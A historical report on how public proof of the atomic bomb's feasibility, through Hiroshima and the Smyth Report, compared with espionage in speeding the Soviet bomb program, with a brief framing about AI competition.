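# Hiroshima as proof that an atomic bomb works, the Soviet crash program, and what the case says about AI rivals

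## What a state had to know and own to build an atomic bomb

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Between those dates, many scientists argued that the biggest secret of the bomb had been that it could be built at all, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. If they were right, public evidence that something works can help a rival more than stolen blueprints, even if it doesn't show how the thing was made. This report calls such evidence "proof of feasibility".

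The Soviet case is the natural test of the idea, but an imperfect one, because Moscow had both the proof and spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program (with British and Canadian partners) that built the first bombs. AI has revived interest in the case, since AI companies often show what a new system can do without revealing how they built it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) looked for hints for people developing later technologies, including AI, but warned them not to treat the history as a detailed guide. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, compared the failed American forecasts of a Soviet bomb with present-day forecasts of AI.

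### Fission and the two bomb materials

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that firing neutrons at uranium broke its nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. The pieces weighed less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass had turned into energy. In *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, Gosling (2010) credits the calculation of this energy to Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, who named the process fission.

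A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two. If these split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, a chain reaction begins. A reactor holds the reaction steady to produce heat, while a bomb lets it keep growing. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview*, that one fission releases about enough energy to visibly move a speck of dust; after some eighty doublings, the energy released is enough to destroy a city. Neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and from a small lump too many escape for the reaction to continue. The critical mass is the amount of material that is just enough to sustain it.

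After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, according to Ord. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published on chain reactions that spring.

The material for a bomb was hard to obtain. Uranium comes in several isotopes, which are versions of an element that differ in weight. Uranium-235, the isotope that can carry an explosive chain reaction, makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Chemical methods cannot separate the two, so the only way to "enrich" uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, is to exploit their very slight difference in weight, over and over, on an enormous scale.

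A state could avoid enriching uranium by making a bomb from plutonium instead. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it within days of absorbing a neutron, and a reactor supplies plenty of neutrons. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them, though the work is dangerous. Enriched uranium and plutonium each required a separate industry, and the Americans built both.

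### Four kinds of knowledge

A government that wanted an atomic bomb had to know four things, which people who talk about "the secret" tend to treat as one. It had to know that a bomb would work. It also had to know which routes to the fissile material would succeed, how much they would cost and how long they would take. Finally, it had to know how to design the weapon and how to run the plants. Route, design and plant operation together make up the method, meaning whatever a rival would have to know to repeat the result.

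Early in the war nobody could be sure that a bomb would work. In the summer of 1940 physicists could state the problem clearly but could not yet tell whether they would ever get a chain reaction, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official Smyth Report of 1945. Estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound or two to tons. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected physicist in the field, said in 1939 that building a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory. Two years later the MAUD Committee, the British group studying the question, estimated that a suitable enrichment plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants ended up costing more than 40 times that.

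Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets, even though it is a single bit of information. He compares a government's position to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays what he bids but only a high enough bid wins anything. A state that spent too little on a bomb, or spent money on something impossible, got nothing. Once one state had succeeded, the others knew that spending enough could produce a bomb.

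In early 1942 German Army Ordnance reviewed the work and judged a nuclear weapon technically feasible. It still declined to build one because of the expense, the risk and the time, and because it expected Germany to win the war soon. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, treats this as a decision about resources rather than a failure of understanding. So informed people could believe a bomb was possible and still choose not to build one. Hiroshima showed not only that the physics permitted a bomb, but that a state had built one in wartime within a few years.

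Even then, a state might not know how to get the material. By the end of 1942 the Americans had four possible enrichment methods and could not tell which would work at full scale, so they pursued more than one. The plants for two of them alone took 52% of the project's cost. They abandoned a third, the centrifuge, which small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later developed into the most efficient method. Scientists could also reject a route by mistake. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a reactor material. The Americans eventually told the British about the error, but the Germans never discovered it. A latecomer could have avoided many such detours with reliable information about which routes had worked, but proof that a bomb is feasible does not include that information.

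Designing the weapon took comparatively little money but a great deal of talent. The uranium bomb was easy to design compared with the rest of the program. The plutonium bomb was so hard that Ord doubts the Americans would have finished it in time without three particular experts. Design is also the part of the program that can be written down most completely, so it is the most useful part for a spy to steal.

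A state also had to know how to run the plants. In his announcement of the Hiroshima raid, which Teaching American History reprints as *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb*, President Truman said that over 65,000 people were then operating them. Much of what such a workforce knows is learned on the job and never written down. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, doubted that the Soviet Union could manage plants of this size. Gordin observes that the physicists thought the secret of the bomb was the physics, while Groves and the engineers thought it was the industry and the logistics.

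### Ore, industry and people

However much a state knew about atomic bombs, it could not build one without the means to act on that knowledge. Wellerstein told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that "the spies can't give you a bomb," and Hiroshima's proof that a bomb works was not enough either.

A state needed uranium first, because both materials are made from it. Hardly anyone had looked for the metal before the war because it had so few uses. Groves secretly tried to buy up the world's supply. Gordin says he secured 97% of all known uranium, while Ord says he secured about 90% of the high-grade ore. Uranium later turned out to be fairly common, but that didn't help a country without mines in 1945, and the shortage slowed the Soviet project.

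A state also needed industrial capacity. In 1943, by one estimate that Wellerstein cites, the Manhattan Project was using over half of all Army construction labor and steel, and the enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 1% of the country's electricity. This was far beyond a laboratory budget. A state had to divert labor and steel from other uses, so the decision belonged to heads of government.

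Trained people were the scarcest thing the project needed, relative to their cost. All scientific work, theoretical and practical, took only about 8% of the American project's budget, yet no country could have found many more first-rate physicists before the war ended, whatever it paid. The United States had a large network of well-funded universities and the scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. Nobody took a careful census, but Ord obtained an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists from the Atomic Heritage Foundation. He distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that a few gifted people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and ordinary labor can buy. A rival can sometimes steal the product of insight but has to do its own grind, although it can do less if it knows which plants not to build.

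### The size of the Manhattan Project

Any later program can be measured against the American one, which cost about $2 billion, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and took three to three and a half years from the decision to build at full speed.

Sources disagree a little on each figure, mostly because they count different things. For money, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, divided as follows (the shares are simple arithmetic on its figures):

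| Where the money went | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the project's cost at $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the monthly accounts don't reach that sum until December 1946. Either way, Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than 80% of the money, and the laboratory that designed the bombs took 4%. The total was affordable for a country at war, equal by Ord's calculation to nine days of American war spending.

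Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found in a once-secret personnel report that the number of contractor employees peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. That count leaves out several thousand military staff, who account for most of the difference from the usual figure of 130,000. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction crews at Hanford, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb at some point during the war. He adds that he has seen estimates of about 600,000 for the first Soviet bomb, but he does not vouch for them. If they are even roughly right, the Soviet Union needed about as many workers as the United States did.

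The first atomic bomb took six and a half years to develop, counting from the discovery of fission, but about three counting from the start of the American crash program, a project with first claim on the state's money, labor and materials for the sake of speed. For nearly half of the longer period, from October 1939 to September 1942, the American government supported the work only in a small way. By the end of that time the work had cost about $15 million, an amount the Army would spend in six days in 1944. Gordin notes that no country since has built a bomb faster, although every later builder knew that it could be done.

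That last fact suggests that proof of feasibility shortens the years of committees and small grants before a government decides whether to build a bomb, rather than the time it takes to build one.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The remark that Hiroshima gave away the largest secret can mean two things. The weak claim is that proof that a bomb could work led the Soviet Union to build one at full speed. The strong claim is that this proof saved the Soviet Union more time than anything its spies stole.

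The weak claim is that Hiroshima moved Stalin by proving the bomb worked. Ord accepts something close to this, writing that the Soviets scaled up their program immediately after Hiroshima, which gave them undeniable proof. The timing fits, but Hiroshima also showed that the United States had the weapon and would use it, and a frightened government may hurry for that reason alone. The Americans had launched their own crash program in 1942 without proof, based on British calculations and a sincere belief that Germany might be ahead. To show that the proof caused Stalin's decision, one has to show that he had been held back by doubt about the bomb rather than by a war that left no resources to spare.

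The strong claim, that proof saved Moscow more time than espionage did, is harder to establish because it compares two histories that never happened: one with the stolen documents but no Hiroshima, and one with Hiroshima but no documents. Historians often estimate that espionage saved one to two years, so proof would have to have saved more than that. Wellerstein doubts that espionage saved very much time, since Soviet scientists ended up repeating the American experiments anyway. If he is right, proof could have saved less time and the strong claim would still hold. The claim could also fail because a state short of uranium has to wait for uranium, whatever it knows. The two savings are also hard to separate, because a stolen document is more useful to a reader who is certain that what it describes works.

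## 1939 to July 1945: Moscow had the intelligence and kept its project small

In October 1941, almost four years before Hiroshima, Soviet intelligence obtained a report in which British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was possible. Much fuller information followed, but with only secret knowledge to go on, the Soviet project was still mostly laboratory work in the summer of 1945. How much of the later crash program Hiroshima can explain depends on whether Stalin had held back because he doubted the bomb, because he was fighting Germany, or because he lacked uranium, plants and people.

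### Soviet fission research before the invasion

Soviet physicists knew without help from spies that a bomb might be possible. Most of the physicists who later built the Soviet bomb came from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, which Abram Ioffe headed, or from its offshoots. Some were already experts on chain reactions when news of fission arrived. In 1939 and 1940 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published papers on the conditions under which a chain reaction in uranium would run steadily or explode. In 1941 they calculated that the critical mass for a bomb was about 10 kilograms, but Germany invaded in June and their paper stayed unpublished.

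The historian David Holloway, who interviewed Khariton, tells this story in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). He considers the figure very significant because it matched a British breakthrough. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had shown that a bomb needed kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Both pairs had started from the same published paper, in which Peierls explained how to calculate a critical mass. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it.

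Other Soviet work was just as advanced. Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without a neutron striking them, and repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause. According to Nuremberg.media's *Location* (2021), Fritz Lange, Vladimir Spinel and Viktor Maslov in Kharkov applied in 1940 for patents on uranium as an explosive and on a centrifuge for enriching it. The Academy of Sciences set up a Uranium Commission that July.

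Petrzhak later said that without the war Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) quotes him with approval, but it is a patriotic history from the institute that grew out of the wartime laboratory. It also gives good reason to doubt his claim, because the laboratory had 20 kilograms of uranium when it opened in 1943 and within months its director was asking for 100 tons.

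### The MAUD report reaches Moscow

The MAUD Committee, which had been checking Frisch and Peierls's argument, finished its report in July 1941. Its members concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that the work would take two or three years. Winston Churchill decided on that basis to go ahead. Franklin Roosevelt heard the findings in October and told his advisers to explore the matter further. John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" Soviet spies in the British establishment, gave the report to Soviet intelligence in London. It reached Moscow that October, and nobody acted on it.

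Holloway gives two reasons. First, German armies were advancing on Moscow, so a weapon three years away could not help. Second, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, distrusted the report because the Cambridge spies' material was so good that he suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the Soviet project, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who wrote that Beria had suspected disinformation "from the beginning". According to the officer, Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future.

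Zhang (2023), in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, adds another motive from published Soviet documents. One of Beria's subordinates had asked him to convene a commission of leading physicists to judge whether atomic energy had military uses. Beria let the proposal drop because he feared it might cause a quarrel with Britain, by then an ally.

In October 1941 the German advance would have been reason enough not to act on the intelligence. Beria's distrust did more lasting harm, because it kept the documents from anyone who could assess them. He had a report for Stalin ready in March 1942 but did not send it until 6 October. In May 1942 military intelligence began asking the Academy of Sciences whether nuclear energy could serve as a weapon. The Academy replied that it had no information on foreign research and thought military use during the war unlikely. The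 officials could not judge the physics in the documents they held, and they had not shown them to the physicists who could. Churchill had been much better placed, because he received the same conclusions from his own scientists.

### An order to find out whether a bomb was possible

Sergei Kaftanov finally got Stalin to act. He handled science for the State Defense Committee, the small group of leaders running the war, and had obtained a captured German general's notebook containing calculations for an atomic bomb. He told Stalin that Germany had begun a project. With the support of Vyacheslav Molotov, the committee's deputy chairman, Kaftanov and Ioffe drafted an order, which Stalin approved on 28 September 1942.

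Kovalchuk and colleagues present this as the moment when the country's leaders heeded their scientists and spies, and emphasize a briefing that Beria wrote for Stalin. But by Zhang's dates, the briefing reached Stalin eight days after the order. Fear of a German bomb probably mattered more than the British report, as it had for the Americans.

The order instructed the Academy to resume research on uranium fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. The battle of Stalingrad was under way, and Stalin was commissioning only a feasibility study.

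Molotov had to find someone to lead the work. He first summoned Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists, who said the atomic bomb was a matter for the future and not a weapon of this war. Molotov then settled on Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Ioffe's institute who was spending the war protecting ships against magnetic mines. Kurchatov also had doubts. He wanted to contribute to the war effort, and he did not see how the country could assemble the people and materials for a bomb in wartime.

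On 27 November 1942 Kurchatov delivered his first written assessment of the intelligence. He concluded that the Soviet Union had fallen behind Britain and America in every aspect of uranium research, and he urged a wide expansion of the work. He also proposed a special committee under Molotov to manage it, with leading scientists among its members. In February 1943 he was instead appointed scientific leader and given a new deadline of 5 July to report on whether a bomb was possible. Stalin did not create a Special Committee until 20 August 1945, and he put Beria in charge of it.

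### What the stolen documents supplied

Kurchatov believed the intelligence. He told the government that the MAUD report was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. During 1943 the intelligence also changed his view of how a bomb could be made. Soviet scientists had considered uranium-238 useless until they learned of the British and American research on plutonium. He wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, the minister supervising him, that the stolen papers had let his laboratory "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

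By 19 May 1944, Kurchatov was certain that atomic bombs could be made. In a statement that Zhang quotes, he said that the method was now clearly established and rejected the widespread Soviet opinion that the uranium problem had no technical solution. He based this on the foreign papers and his own laboratory's calculations and experiments. The statement confirms that many informed people in the Soviet Union doubted the bomb, but it also shows that the project's scientific leader had stopped doubting it more than a year before Hiroshima, without any public proof.

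The most detailed material came later, from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* names Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist with the British team, and Ted Hall, a young American physicist, as the source of the plans for the plutonium bomb. They supplied mostly design knowledge. Fuchs also passed on measurements of how plutonium behaved, which Soviet scientists could not make because they had no plutonium samples. The Soviet scientists had not known about one of its properties, which created a serious problem for the bomb's designers.

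In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote that he had spent a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence material, but he could share it with almost no one. He presented the ideas in seminars as his own, or let colleagues believe that another Soviet group had done the work, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. The secrecy protected the spies, but it also prevented him from showing the evidence to a factory director who refused to give him workers.

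### A project of about a thousand people

Such refusals were common. Kurchatov began in 1943 with his 20 kilograms of uranium, a gram of radium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. In *On the Necessity of Demobilizing V.M. Kelman* (1943), a note to Pervukhin, he asked that the army release one talented physicist, but it kept Kelman until December 1945.

Mel'nikova (2020), in *The staffing issue of the Soviet atomic project*, uses declassified files to show that this was no exception. Many of Pervukhin's requests for staff were refused on the grounds that a transfer would disrupt other work. One aviation institute waited half a year for ten skilled workers to help build an experimental enrichment device, and got them only after a special letter from Molotov. She describes the leadership in this period, Stalin above all, as cautious about an undertaking with no guaranteed result.

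Kurchatov complained about this to Beria on 29 September 1944, in a letter that the Wilson Center has published as *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. He wrote that foreign governments had concentrated scientific and engineering power on the problem at a scale new to science, while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues print, he said that raw materials and enrichment were in the worst state, and that many of the organizations involved were making no progress because they underestimated the problem's importance and nobody was in overall charge.

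On 3 December 1944 the State Defense Committee put Beria in charge of the project, although according to Mel'nikova he had been overseeing it since the middle of the year. Work sped up, but the project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, possibly fewer. He bases this partly on memoranda of May 1945 in which Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin to expand the project over the following year, including about 400 more people, counting support staff, for Kurchatov's laboratory.

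The published Soviet documents broadly support the total. According to Mel’nikova, the plan for 1945 was to add more than 600 people to Kurchatov's laboratory, bringing it to 855, which implies a staff of up to about 250 in 1944. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the 1944 staff at only 100, perhaps because their figure is for earlier in the year. The laboratory also missed its 1945 target, since the files repeatedly record that specialists had not arrived. A plausible estimate for the whole project, including other institutes, is 1,000 people or a little less.

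The figure of 400 has less support, because Mel’nikova does not mention the request and the number rests on Holloway's account of the memoranda. If Holloway is right, Kurchatov and Beria were asking in May for fewer people than the existing plan had already promised them, which suggests that they were trying to fill empty posts.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project had more than a hundred times as many people as the Soviet project. Holloway has also seen an estimate of about 1,000 people for the German project.

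### The July warning and Truman's remark

Soviet intelligence knew that the Americans were about to test their bomb. The National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security* (1945) is a translation of an urgent message that Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, sent Beria on 10 July. Citing several reliable agents, Merkulov reported that the first test explosion was due that day, though it took place on 16 July. He expected a force equal to 5,000 tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was three to four times as strong.

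Nobody has established whether Stalin saw the message before he left for the Potsdam conference with Harry Truman and Churchill. The editors of the Russian documents think it quite possible, because the original is missing from Beria's papers and Beria may have given it to Stalin. They add that no one had searched Stalin's archive for it. It is also unclear whether Moscow knew what the Americans would do with the bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported that they would use it against Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Stalin knew of such a plan.

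At Potsdam Truman walked over to Stalin after a session and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. The witnesses could not agree on what happened next:

- Truman wrote that Stalin hoped the Americans would use it against Japan.
- Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only "thank you".
- Stalin's interpreter said that he nodded and did not speak.

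Churchill came away convinced that Stalin had never heard of the bomb. He was wrong, since Stalin had signed orders expanding his own project. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, later said the Americans had kept the remark casual on purpose because they feared Stalin would hurry into the war against Japan if he understood the weapon's power.

Stalin's remarks to his own side afterwards matter more here than his reply to Truman. Holloway cites three Soviet memoirs, by Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, in which Stalin says roughly that the Soviet project must speed up, or that the Americans will use the bomb to shape the postwar settlement. If they remembered correctly, Stalin had decided to hurry about two weeks before Hiroshima because he feared American pressure. But memoirs written long after the event are weak evidence for the timing of a decision.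 Holloway also finds no sign that the conversation had any practical effect before the bomb fell, and the Soviet army did not change its date for attacking Japan.

### Disbelief, the war or lack of means

The war explains most of the delay up to 1944. A state fighting for survival had little reason to put scarce labor into a weapon that would arrive too late, and even Kurchatov and Kapitsa thought so. The war explains less of the delay after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Moscow then had its best intelligence yet, including a description of a nearly finished bomb, but the known requests were still for a bigger laboratory rather than an industry. This evidence is only suggestive, because three months is a short time and the Soviet Union was moving half a million troops east to fight Japan.

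The Soviet Union was short of resources, above all uranium. The shortage could slow any program Stalin ordered, but it does not explain why he had not ordered a crash program. The country was as ruined on 20 August 1945 as it had been in May, yet half a year after the August decree the new agency in charge of the atomic plants employed 17,500 people. Stalin took them from other industries, which he could have started doing earlier.

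The remaining explanation is partial disbelief. Stalin and Beria believed in the bomb enough to pay for research and keep their spies working on it, but they seem to have doubted that it would work soon enough, and matter enough, to deserve first claim on a devastated economy. The evidence for their state of mind is thin: one officer's account of Beria's suspicions, Mel’nikova's reading of the official record, and Kurchatov's complaints. Still, partial disbelief fits the size of the project better than the other two explanations do.

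Hiroshima can therefore explain only why the Soviet atomic project suddenly became the top priority. The project already existed, and its scientists already knew which materials to pursue and what design might work. Kurchatov had been convinced since at least May 1944, but the politicians still needed convincing in the summer of 1945.

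## August 1945: what Hiroshima and the Smyth Report revealed

Eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, predicted in a report for the Secretary of War that revealing the bomb would start an arms race. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that, unless governments first agreed on effective controls, the race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of nuclear weapons.

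### The case for keeping the bomb hidden

Franck's committee thought secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and the committee thought they could retrace the American steps however much the Americans hid. It did not expect a uranium monopoly to work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits.

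That left the government to choose how the world would first learn of the bomb. If its leaders thought international control was possible, the committee wanted them to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then offer to renounce it. If they thought agreement unlikely, the committee saw a case for postponing even the demonstration. The Americans were about to learn how to turn thorium and ordinary uranium into bomb material, and five or six years of that work could give them a substantial stockpile. Meanwhile other nations would enter the race reluctantly and by guesswork, without "definite knowledge that the 'thing does work.'"

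Scientists who thought the physics was common knowledge still wanted to withhold this last fact, because knowing the physics would not by itself persuade a government to pay for a bomb.

The committee also gave reasons against waiting. Without a demonstration, the American public might not pay for further research, and the country would waste the extra time. Enough information might leak to start the race anyway, with the United States then at a disadvantage. Other governments might also trust Washington less if they learned it had been developing such a weapon in secret. A later edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), makes the point about leaks more bluntly: other nations might already be "not entirely unaware" of the American achievements, in which case postponement might gain nothing.

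The leaks were real, but they had not affected Soviet leaders in the way the committee expected a public demonstration would. The Soviet Union had much better information than guesswork, yet it was still behaving like the reluctant entrant the committee had imagined.

The committee estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level if the United States kept working. The Soviet test came four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. The forecast was good partly by luck, because the committee did not know about the spies and assumed that the Soviet Union would have uranium. David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it.

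### What Truman's announcement gave away

The American government did not wait. On 6 August a single aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, and President Truman's announcement gave the rest of the world four important pieces of information:

- The bomb worked, and an aircraft could carry it.
- It had exploded with more force than 20,000 tons of TNT.
- The program had cost about $2 billion.
- It had required a new industry, with 125,000 workers at the peak of construction.

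Truman declined to describe the production methods, but the price he announced was valuable information for any government considering a bomb. Toby Ord compares the situation to an all-pay auction in which Truman had just announced a winning bid. Even the MAUD Committee had badly underestimated the cost. Governments could now budget realistically, and many could see that they had no hope of affording a bomb.

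The figures also showed that the American project was a different kind of undertaking from the Soviet one. Gosling compares its plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American automobile industry. Kurchatov had already told Beria about the difference in scale, but his information came from secret sources that Beria had once distrusted. Unlike a document the enemy might have planted, the destruction of Hiroshima could not be faked.

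### The Smyth Report

Six days after Hiroshima, the Army published a history of the project that the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written at Groves's request. It described the work at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and explained fission and the chain reaction. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014), Alex Wellerstein knows of no other case in which a government used such a weapon and then immediately published a book on how it was made.

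The civilian scientists wanted the Smyth Report because they thought citizens of a democracy needed the facts to judge atomic policy. The army wanted it in order to restrict people who had worked on the project to discussing only what the report contained. To decide what to include, Groves, Smyth and the physicist Richard Tolman drew up the first rules for declassifying information about nuclear weapons.

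Groves wanted to protect the details. He worried less about the general picture, including which methods of making bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought foreigners could easily piece it together from newspapers. Critics at the time objected that the general picture was the valuable part, because anyone who knew which methods worked would discover the details while pursuing them.

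The critics had a strong argument, because the Smyth Report revealed part of the method for building a bomb as well as the fact that one was feasible. Smyth told readers which of the competing enrichment methods had succeeded and that graphite reactors worked. They could not have inferred either fact from the explosion at Hiroshima.

The Smyth Report left out much of the plant engineering and did not mention implosion, the technique of crushing a plutonium core with explosives, on which the Nagasaki bomb depended. Moscow had already obtained the implosion design from Fuchs and Hall, so the report and the spies together covered both the routes to fissile material and the design of the bomb.

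### Soviet readers of the Smyth Report

Soviet translators worked quickly. The Russian edition, Smyth (1946), *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei*, came from a state publisher of railway books in Moscow.

In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation with the American editions and found signs that the translators had read them very closely. The first American version, of which the Army printed only about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence about an unforeseen "poisoning" effect that had almost stopped the Hanford reactors. Some fission products interfere with the chain reaction as they accumulate. The sentence is missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945, evidently because someone in the project had second thoughts about it. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they included the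 missing sentence word for word.

Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the text in great detail, and that the Americans had to regard the information as compromised. The translators may have used the British edition of 1945, which also contained the sentence, rather than one of the rare first copies. Either way, the problem had surprised the Americans in a finished plant, but Soviet reactor designers could read about it and plan for it in advance.

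The book also reached people far from the atomic project. The future novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote that he had borrowed a copy for two nights in a labor camp. Soon afterwards, in a Moscow prison, he gave a talk on it to a group of inmates led by the biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the effects of radiation. Timofeev-Ressovsky had been in prison for a year and knew nothing of the bomb, yet he could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood. Historians are cautious about Solzhenitsyn's stories, but this one is a plausible example of how much a trained listener can reconstruct from a layman's summary.

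The routes described in the Smyth Report mostly confirmed what Kurchatov already knew. The report may have helped him more by being public. He had to hide the stolen papers from almost everyone, but he could hand an engineer or a factory director an official American account in Russian.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Ten German scientists heard the news of Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held them from July 1945 to January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations. The group included Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, and Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission (Europhysics News, 2007). Most had worked on uranium during the war, but none had built a bomb, and they knew almost nothing about the American program. Their conversations are therefore the nearest thing to an experiment on how proof that a bomb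 works affects experts who do not know how to build one.

Heisenberg had thought a bomb possible in principle. But by 1941, according to Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, he had concluded that Germany could not build one during the war, and that its enemies probably could not either. On the night of 6 August, he told his companions that about a year earlier an acquaintance in the German Foreign Office had said the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Asked whether that was possible, he had answered "with complete conviction" that it was not. His account appears in the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, a British record in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents.

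At dinner that evening, Heisenberg did not believe the news at first. He asked whether the announcement had contained the word "uranium", and when the others said no, he decided the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. He suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities. The Allies might have ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, he said, but not ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn was puzzled, because Heisenberg had once told him that 50 kilograms would be enough.

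At nine o'clock the group heard the full BBC bulletin, accepted that the bomb was real, and soon began trying to work out how the Americans had done it. Later that night Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed that anyone could obtain it pure, and he then attempted the calculation.

Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), follow his reasoning step by step. Each fission in pure uranium-235 releases about two neutrons, so the number of neutrons doubles with each generation. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴, roughly enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram. Heisenberg assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimeters between collisions. A particle that changes direction at random after every step typically gets only as far as the length of a step multiplied by the square root of the number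 of steps:

6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

He concluded that a bomb needed a sphere of uranium-235 with a radius of 54 centimeters, which he thought would weigh about a ton. A sphere that size would actually weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

Heisenberg's model of the chain reaction was a bigger problem than his arithmetic. He assumed the sphere had to be large enough to contain a neutron's path through all 80 generations. But a chain reaction can grow even if many neutrons escape, as long as those that remain produce more than enough to replace them. A radius of roughly the distance a neutron travels between collisions can be sufficient.

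On 14 August Heisenberg gave the others a lecture on the bomb, this time using the right approach. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) gives his new result as a critical radius of 6.2 centimeters. A uranium sphere of that size works out to about 19 kilograms, whereas his estimate eight days earlier had been in tons.

### How much Heisenberg learned from the news

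Experts disagree about how much of this was new to Heisenberg. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation during the war. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, took the same view in *The German Uranium Project* (2000). The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe as adding that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried." On this reading, the news of Hiroshima prompted him to do the calculation.

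Meyer and Schwarz argue instead that Heisenberg had known the critical mass to within an order of magnitude all along. They cite a German report of early 1942 that put it between 10 and 100 kilograms, and Hahn's memory of a figure of 50. They suggest that Heisenberg gave the false figure at dinner because he suspected hidden microphones and wanted to keep German knowledge as a bargaining chip. They think he later used the random walk only to give Hahn, a chemist, a simple explanation.

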